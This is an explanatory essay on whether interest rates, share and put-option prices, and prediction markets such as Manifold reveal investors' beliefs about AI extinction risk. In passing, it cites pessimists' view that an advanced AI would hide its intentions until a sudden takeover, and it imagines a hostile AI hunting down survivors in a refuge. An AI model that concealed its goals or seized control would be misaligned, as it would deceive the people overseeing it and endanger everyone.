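A ten-year bond with m = $0.75 costs $0.75 and yields 2.9% a year if q is zero. If q is 10%, it costs $0.675 and yields 4.0%, whether investors expect a 10% chance of doom, a 10% chance of bliss, or a 5% chance of each. In the 2023 model, doom and a very rich future had nearly the same effect on the 30-year rate. Here the effect is exactly the same, so no amount of data on a single bond can distinguish them.

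The formula allows a different test, which compares two bonds that pay on the same date. The factor (1 − q) appears in both prices and cancels when one is divided by the other, so a change in the chance of doom or bliss cannot change the ratio. The study compares ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones and finds that the ratio moved around releases at maturities of nine years and more. The ordinary bonds gained relative to the linked ones, as they would if investors expected less inflation in the distant future. The movement is only marginally significant at the shorter of these maturities, but it counts against doom and bliss as the whole explanation.

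In the 2025 version, the believed yearly chance of "doom or bliss" would have to fall by 0.132 points per release. In the 2026 version, it would have to fall by 0.098 points, or alternatively expected yearly growth would have to fall by 0.049 points, assuming θ = 2. Over 30 releases, the 2026 figures add up to a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss, or 1.47 points in expected yearly growth.

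The first of those totals is hard to believe. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over thirty years. The 30-year real rate averaged 1.6% in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Without any prospect of extinction or abundance, that rate would have been about −1.3%. Faster-than-expected AI progress would also have had to make investors less worried about extinction or less hopeful about abundance. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call this calculation's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

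### Open models and the opposite result

The economist Daniel Björkegren repeated the exercise with a wider set of models in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). The paper covers 47 releases, 24 of them closed and 23 open-weight (anyone can download and run the model). Most of the open ones came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, as in the original study, but rose by about the same amount around open ones. Across all releases, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

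Fear of extinction could explain part of this pattern. Yudkowsky has called open-sourcing AI "sheer catastrophe", since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Investors who agreed would want higher rates after each open release, but they would have little reason to think that closed releases make everyone safer. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, or between models near the frontier and models well behind it, which fear of extinction does not easily explain. Openness may instead affect who earns money from AI, or how much other companies borrow to use it.

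Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away. That conflicts with the most striking result in the later version of the original study, though the two studies use different samples. In some of his tests, the rise in yields around open releases is hard to distinguish from their general upward trend. The evidence for a fall around closed releases is stronger. But if releases as a whole left yields unchanged, there is no large cumulative change in beliefs about doom to explain.

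### Models in which AI moves rates without killing anyone

Several economists have built models in which AI moves the rate on safe loans for other reasons. Caleb Maresca published one in 2025 in which AI raises the rate, and another in 2026, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, in which the rate can fall. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the 2026 paper alongside work by Ricardo Caballero (2026) and by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron (2026). They also consider the textbook argument that good news about technology makes companies want to invest.

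| Model | Safe real rate | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Maresca, 2025 | Rises | People compete for wealth before automation, because wealth will decide who gains from it |
| Maresca, 2026 | Stays near zero while growth goes from 2% to 11% | The gains go to owners of risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds miss out |
| Caballero, 2026 | Falls | The gains go to rich households, which save more of what they get |
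| Kung and colleagues, 2026 | Falls | Faster growth improves the government's finances, so its debt looks safer |
| Investment demand | Rises | Companies borrow more to build and equip |

Maresca's two models differ in whose behaviour sets the interest rate. In the first, everyone wants to hold as much wealth as possible when the machines take over, so people will lend beforehand only at a high rate. In the second, households that own shares get richer, while others depend mainly on wages and want safe savings in case they lose that income. The Ramsey rule with θ = 1 would turn nine extra points of growth into nine extra points of interest. It fails in the second model because g has to be the consumption growth of the people buying the bonds, which may be falling while the national average rises sharply.

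We can't tell from the release studies which of these models is right, but they do provide a little evidence against one. If investors had come to see American government debt as safer, the price of insurance against a default should have dropped around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi find that the price mostly didn't change.

All five mechanisms concern growth and who gets it. They require people to be alive to collect wages, own shares and receive interest, so in the formula above they change m (or, for Kung and colleagues, the safety of the payment) but not q. None of them weakens the argument that extinction risk on its own raises rates, but they make that effect much harder to see. Suppose investors came to believe in a 1% yearly chance of extinction, which adds about one percentage point to the rate, and workers' fear for their wages took one point off. The rate would not change,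 and an observer would conclude that nobody was worried about either.

### Who would correct a wrong rate?

A price reflects a risk only if somebody trades on that risk. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to consistently beat the market. It relies on traders who profit from correcting pricing mistakes. Chow and colleagues proposed two trades for anyone who thinks transformative AI is close and interest rates are too low, and estimated that $1 trillion was at stake.

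The first trade is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying it back for less after rates rise. At a 3% real rate, a bond that pays $1 in thirty years costs about $0.41. If the rate rises to 6%, the price falls to $0.17 and the short seller gains 58% of the sale price. If the rate falls to 2%, the price rises to $0.55 and the short seller loses 34%. The second trade is to borrow now and spend the money, or give it away, while there is still time.

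Critics object that an investor who shorts bonds and is right about doom never enjoys the profit, and that one person borrowing to spend more is far too small to move the rate. Chow and colleagues reply that the short seller doesn't have to wait for the end. If other investors become frightened beforehand, rates will rise while everyone is still alive to spend the profit. The short seller would lose out only if a sudden takeover gave markets no warning. The borrower benefits in any case, having already spent the money.

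The reply is right about the order of payment, but the first trade can also fail because fear of an AI disaster that leaves survivors can lower interest rates. Short sellers would then lose money just as their fears were starting to come true.

Short sellers would also have to withstand losses while they waited. One who started in October 2023, when the 30-year real rate averaged 2.48%, would have been down about 20% eleven months later, when it averaged 1.93%. Lenders demand more collateral as losses grow. A short position held from January 2023 to August 2026 would have done well, because a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays a single sum at maturity would have lost nearly 30% of its value after inflation. But most of that profit would have come from deficits and inflation, so it is poor evidence that the market was wrong about AI.

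Extinction wouldn't undermine the second trade, but a mistake about its date could. The objection about size is also stronger than the reply suggests. A person can gain from borrowing without moving the market, but then the market rate doesn't reflect that person's belief. Suppose the owners of 2% of all wealth put the yearly chance of extinction at 20% and everyone else puts it at zero. If each belief is weighted by its holder's wealth, the rate rises by only about 0.4 percentage points. Believers who act on their fears also spend their money sooner, so their influence on the rate shrinks every year.

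Most professional investors don't seem to be considering extinction at all. Emily Peck of Axios asked some of them about it in September 2026, after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, who answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the end of civilisation isn't necessarily a question that comes up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helps AI companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about an AI failure like the faulty CrowdStrike software update, which cost that company a large part of its market value.

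These are a handful of remarks, mostly about AI companies' shares, and the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinions are "all over the map". Still, it is sensible for analysts to ignore extinction in their work. They choose among investments that extinction would wipe out together, so its probability cancels, just as it does in the ratio of two bonds. That probability matters only to someone deciding whether to save or spend. Interest rates can therefore reflect a considered view of extinction only if savers have formed one themselves, since the analysts who advise them have no reason to.

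## Trades and contracts that pay out before the end

The economist Tyler Cowen keeps asking why people who fear AI don't trade on that fear. In January 2023 he shared the interest-rate argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* That November, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he wrote that the risk of doom "does not show up in market prices". He argued that anyone who expected AI to end the world could probably profit before then by shorting the market, or holding investments that gain when share prices fall. If nothing else, they could give the profits away before the end. He had asked AI pessimists whether they had changed their investments to match their beliefs, and almost all had said no.

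Shorting shares directly can bring unlimited losses if prices keep rising. A put option, which gains value when a share or index falls below a set price, is safer because the buyer can lose only what it cost. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (October 2024) listed ten excuses Tyler Cowen had heard from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money. The excuses included not knowing when the world would end and not needing money if it did. Cowen called them all "first-order wrong" and advised buying puts regularly with a small part of one's wealth.

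By August 2026, Cowen was recommending in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* that people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only if the market falls very far, and keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. He thinks many bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include a visible catastrophe in which the owner could sell the puts well before everyone dies. If no catastrophe comes, the owner has paid for insurance they didn't need.

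Cowen suspects that people who won't buy the puts don't really expect doom, and he counts calm markets as evidence against them. Both conclusions assume that doom, or the fear of it, would push share prices down while people could still sell.

### Would believers sell their shares?

Cowen's August post replied to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thought shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Buying puts addresses the first objection, because their cost is limited and Chivers could own shares as well. The second objection holds only if there is no crash before the end.

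Many pessimists told Tyler Cowen at a conference in Berkeley in 2024 that there would be no warning signs before a catastrophe, because an advanced AI would hide its intentions. He answered in Marginal Revolution (2024) that they were predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would ever persuade another investor. This is a good reply to someone who expects the danger to build up over twenty years, but a weaker one to someone who expects a takeover within three years or thinks the evidence will become convincing only in the last few days.

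The reply also assumes that investors who are persuaded will sell their shares. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking, gives a reason they might not. In its model, an investor splits savings between a safe bond, an AI share and a share in another business. A high chance of doom is a reason to spend more now, but it doesn't change the best mix of the three, since extinction would wipe out all of them. If enough people spent more and saved less, shares and bonds would fall together. However, the model holds each share's average return and riskiness constant over time, so it excludes by assumption the crash that Cowen expects.

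In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend large purchases of call options, which pay if the market rises steeply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this might kill everyone, and the first belief matters more for an investor. Yglesias says the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" for their view that it isn't more clearly distinct from AI optimism.

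Cowen doesn't count such purchases as a test of belief, because people can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on their shares. That is fair about Nvidia stock but less fair about the call options, which expire worthless unless the market soars. In 2023 Cowen himself suggested betting on larger swings, and investors can do that by owning both puts and calls, which together profit from any large move. Yglesias's acquaintances already own the calls, but calls pay off in the boom that optimists also expect, so owning them doesn't show how likely the acquaintances think doom is.

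Donors have another reason to own AI shares. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that if fears about AI turn out to be mistaken, money will have much less influence on the course of the century. Donors should therefore want to be rich in the futures where AI is powerful, and might buy AI shares even if the shares are fairly priced.

### Why share prices cannot show doom

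If pessimists and optimists both buy AI shares, high prices could reflect either view. In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues likewise call it futile to extract expectations about AI from share prices. A share pays only in futures with aligned AI, since unaligned AI would make every share worthless. Even aligned AI might not enrich shareholders. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at the time, and a government might seize a company that had built something so powerful. The leading developer might also not be listed on a stock exchange.

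Faster expected growth also has an uncertain effect on share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them. Suppose a company earns $4 a year forever and the discount rate is 4%. Its shares are then worth $4/0.04 = $100. If AI doubles its profits but triples the discount rate to 12%, the shares fall to $8/0.12, or about $67. In the simplest models, where dividends and consumption grow together, faster growth lowers share prices relative to dividends if θ is above 1, raises them if θ is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if θ is exactly 1.

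A commenter under the appendix objected that chipmakers' share prices are easier to interpret. Most chipmakers are publicly traded, private rivals can't easily displace them, and their shares should rise relative to the rest of the market if investors expect rapid AI progress. Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in under a year at the time. The objection seems right, and the relative price of chip shares is therefore a reasonable gauge of expected demand for AI. However, demand for chips would be high on the way to either a good or a bad outcome.

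Investors may buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy these shares as partial insurance against a sudden leap in AI that would take their income. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents produced most of the paper. In the model, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's consumption by 25%. The portion of all dividends that comes from AI companies rises from 15% to 32%, so AI shares pay well when the household is short of money, which raises their price. Some leaps in the model can also cause extinction, which makes this insurance worth less.

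| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that a leap causes extinction | AI shares: price / dividend | Other shares: price / dividend | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

AI shares are 1.7 times as expensive as others in both the first row and the last, although one row has no extinction risk and the other has a yearly risk of 0.2%, or about 6% over thirty years. An observer who knew only the ratio could not tell the two cases apart. Real investors also disagree about profits, so the ratio is much harder to interpret in practice than in the model.

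### What a put option measures

Puts look more promising, since they pay out on bad news. To use invented numbers, suppose a share index stands at $100 and a one-year put, which gives the right to sell at $60, costs $0.40. If the index falls to $40, the holder can buy at $40 and sell at $60, and so receives $20, or 50 times the stake.

Let p be the yearly chance of doom, and let s be the chance that doom, if it happens, begins with such a crash early enough for the holder to sell the put and spend the money. Ignoring other crashes, each dollar spent on puts returns 50 × p × s dollars on average.

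| Yearly chance of doom (p) | Share with a crash first (s) | Expected return per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | $0.20 |
| 2% | 30% | $0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | $0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | $2.50 |

The puts pay for themselves only if p × s is above 2%. Someone who believes the yearly chance of doom is 0.4%, or roughly 25% by 2100, would lose 80 cents of every dollar on average, even if a crash always came before doom. Someone who expects doom within a few years but thinks it will probably be sudden would lose 50 cents. Cowen's challenge is strongest against people in the last row, who expect doom soon and expect the world to see it coming.

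Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, because it pays when people need the money most. This argument for buying puts is stronger if an AI disaster leaves survivors, who would have years to spend the proceeds, than if everyone dies a few months after the crash. The puts also expire, so someone who starts buying them ten years too early, at $10,000 a year, has spent $100,000 by the time the danger arrives.

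An outsider can learn even less from the price of a put than from the refusal to buy one, because recessions, wars and burst bubbles also cause crashes. If c is the yearly chance of a sufficiently deep crash from any other cause, a put that pays $50 in such a crash is worth $50 × (p × s + c). A market price of $1 then implies that p × s + c is 2%. Ordinary crashes could account for all of it. If they account for half, then p × s is 1%, which fits a 2% chance of doom with a 50% chance that a crash comes first, or a 10% chance of doom with a 10% chance that a crash comes first. Sellers of puts also charge more than the average payout because they have to pay in bad times, so the 2% is an overestimate.

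### Extinction questions on Manifold

Manifold, a play-money exchange, has lent traders back some of their stakes without interest, so bets that take years to settle tie up less mana, its play currency. These loans work like the interest that Kalshi and Polymarket pay, and they have the same limitation.

Another Manifold question on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 "resolves N/A in 2027", which means the site will cancel it and return the stakes. Nobody can profit by buying NO and waiting, so the downward pressure on the price described earlier should be weaker. A list of related questions beneath Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed it at 12% in September 2024, when the ordinary version stood at 7%. The gap is in the expected direction, though the two questions may have attracted different people. But cancellation also removes the reward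 for being right. One reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called many such markets "mana-weighted polls", a description that fits this question especially well.

Prices on these questions can be inconsistent with each other. Extinction from any cause before 2030 must be at least as likely as extinction from AI before 2030, yet a commenter on Manifold noted that the first question was trading below the second. Normally, traders would correct this by buying YES on the cheap question and NO on the expensive one. Here the YES share would be wasted money, because buying NO alone earns more in every future with survivors. Nobody therefore has a reason to bring the two prices into line.

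### Smaller disasters and steps on the way

A proxy contract is a bet on an observable event thought to correlate with doom or survival, and it pays out while people are alive. Scrooge McDuck created questions about AI causing smaller numbers of deaths, hoping that their prices would trace a curve. In many kinds of disaster, the chance of a given death toll falls fairly regularly as the toll rises. Suppose traders gave a 20% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 2% chance of at least 10 million. Each thousandfold increase in deaths cuts the chance to a tenth, and extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gives about 0.2%.

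That last step assumes a particular shape for the curve, and the two sides disagree about that shape. Many pessimists expect few deaths until an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, pointed out that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everybody. The price can reflect only the chance that AI kills more than 5% of people and Manifold still settles its questions. A trader could therefore sell this contract at a low price and still think doom likely. Such questions also need a rule for which deaths to attribute to AI. Scrooge McDuck was unsure whether to count deaths from a virus that a laboratory designed using AI and that then escaped.

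It is also possible to divide the path to doom into steps and multiply their probabilities. The commenter on Manifold did this with forecasts from Metaculus:

- 50% for weak general AI by the start of 2027
- 48% for superintelligence within three years of that
- 50% for a bad transition to a world with superintelligence
- 75% that an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95%
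- 40% that so large a loss would end in extinction

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 3.6%. The commenter thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. If the first two happen quickly, the later ones are probably more likely. Contracts can test the early steps, but optimists and pessimists disagree most about the last two, where contracts still have the payout problem.

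Bets on AI progress settle well before any extinction. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen before 2030. These included high scores on mathematics and programming tests, a billion-dollar training run, and a robot that could reliably unload and wash dishes. In September 2024, traders on Manifold gave them a 1.9% chance of winning. The traders were nearly certain of substantial AI progress but put extinction by 2030 at 7%, which suggests that forecasts of progress are a poor guide to extinction risk.

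### Protective policies

Pessimists could also bet that governments will adopt policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or a treaty between the United States and China. If the policy passes, they win money and expect to live to spend it. If it fails, they lose money they might not have had long to spend. They should therefore pay more for a YES contract than the policy's probability alone justifies.

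*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* uses a die to show how extinction risk can raise the price a buyer will pay for a contract. The contract pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, an event with a 50% chance. The risk of extinction is 10%, unless the die shows 1, which makes extinction certain. The average risk is then 10% if the contract wins and 40% if it loses. Out of 100 possible futures, there are survivors in 45 where the contract wins and in 30 where it loses. A buyer who cares only about futures with survivors will pay up to 45/75, or $0.60.

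Running the calculation backwards gives some information about doom. If everyone agreed that a moratorium had a 50% chance and its YES share cost $0.60, traders would have to think survival was 1.5 times as likely with the moratorium as without it. But the price shows only this ratio, so it would be the same if survival were 90% likely with the moratorium and 60% without, or 30% with it and 20% without. The chance of the moratorium is also a matter of opinion, and an ordinary disagreement about Congress could easily move the price by ten cents.

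The effect also depends on timing. If the question settles in 2028 and doom comes in 2035, both sides have seven years to spend their winnings, and the price should stay near 50 cents. A successful policy might also create so much abundance that money hardly matters, which would reduce what pessimists will pay. A large bet on YES also gives anyone who can block the policy a reason to take the other side.

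### Growth bets and GDP-linked securities

Caplan also has a bet with Barnett on whether growth will become explosive by 2043. In September 2024, traders on Manifold gave Barnett a 23% chance of winning. The winner could collect after a boom, so the bet avoids the payout problem in the good outcome. It can't show how likely extinction is, because extinction before any boom would leave the bet unsettled. It could still help interpret interest rates by giving a separate estimate of growth.

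A security linked to gross domestic product (GDP) could do this with more money at stake. Argentina, Greece and Ukraine have issued securities that pay extra when their economies grow quickly. Suppose instead that the US government sold the right to a tiny fixed fraction of American output in thirty years. If output grew 67-fold, so would the payment. With θ = 1, each dollar would be worth one sixty-seventh as much to the owner, provided consumption grew as fast as output. These two effects cancel, so the price would still depend on the risk of extinction but not on expected growth.

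With impatience of 1% a year and no extinction risk, such a claim on output thirty years from now would cost about 74 cents for each dollar that the same fraction of output is worth today. A 10% chance of extinction within those thirty years would lower the price to 67 cents. In principle, the security's price could distinguish the risk of extinction from the prospect of great wealth, which an ordinary bond's price cannot do.

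In practice, this would need a very precise estimate of impatience, since a rate of 1.35% a year instead of 1% lowers the price by the same seven cents. The cancellation also fails if θ isn't 1. At θ = 0.5, close to the average that Chow and colleagues estimated, a guaranteed 67-fold boom would make the claim about eight times as valuable and hide the effect of any plausible extinction risk. Changes in the price might be more useful than its level, but the existing securities come from governments that have defaulted before, and buyers worry first about another default.

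### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes shelter tickets that should become more valuable as disaster approaches. He imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power, staffed by people who know how to hunt, gather and maintain the equipment. It also has thirty places for amateurs. A ticket reserves one of those places for a certain period, and people can trade tickets years in advance. If disaster strikes during that period, the staff seal the doors with the ticket holders inside.

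The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, wealth and the local economy. To remove these influences, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with an equally plain resort that offers no protection, such as a cheap hotel with the refuge dug underneath. The number of resort tickets that traders will give for one refuge ticket measures the danger. Suppose a week in either place is worth $500, the chance of disaster that week is 0.1%, half the ticket holders would arrive in time, and each would value survival at $1 million. The refuge ticket is worth an extra 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 million = $500, so it is worth two resort tickets. If the chance of disaster doubles, it is worth three.

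Hanson cares most about conditional tickets, which are valid only if some event happens first. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets when a policy goes ahead than when it doesn't, traders think the policy makes disaster less likely. The comparison works without an agreed value for survival, as long as that value is the same in both cases. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, and accepts that somebody would have to subsidise the scheme. He also lists problems he can't fully solve, including changes in the number of places available and the risk that the staff won't honour tickets.

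For AI the difficulty is more basic, because a ticket has value only in disasters that people in the refuge survive, and if they survive, humanity isn't extinct. The ratio might give warning of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. But a hostile AI that could find and open the refuge would make the ticket worthless, so if traders expected only that kind of disaster, the ratio would stay at one however likely they thought it was. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* describes the payout problem as partly solvable in this way, and gives more weight to the concern that people are irrational about existential risk and that markets do little to discipline them.

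### Betting on what other people will think

The remaining designs pay out based on people's opinions. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A trader who expects others to become frightened can buy now and sell to them later, just as Chow and colleagues' short seller hopes to profit from other investors' fear.

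A bet on AI risk can pay out early if it is tied to a survey. Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays according to whether the median answer in the next large survey of AI experts is above 5%. The market stood at 69% in May 2026. Traders will be paid soon, so they have a reason to predict the experts' answers accurately, even if the experts underestimate or overestimate the risk.

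Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* tries to use better-informed judges. Its creator will ask experts in 2100 what chance of AI catastrophe before 2075 people should have assigned in 2023. The price was 38% in September 2025. The experts could conclude that humanity had been lucky, so their answer needn't be near zero. But they would be judging only from worlds that turned out well. A commenter also asked what would happen if the creator had died by then. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth about five cents today, so traders have little to gain from correcting even a large error in the price.

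Forecasting tournaments can avoid the wait through reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what another group of careful forecasters will say and the organisers reward those who come closest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed its forecasts in October 2022, used this method for questions too distant to settle. Its estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 1% to 6%, according to the commenter on Manifold.

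The method works if thinking hard about the truth is the best way to predict what other thoughtful people will conclude. It gives everyone a reason to study the arguments, and nobody has to survive a catastrophe to collect. But someone who believes the risk is 30% and expects the other group to say 1% can expect the best score by predicting 1%. Organisers can ask for that person's own estimate separately, but they can't reward its accuracy.
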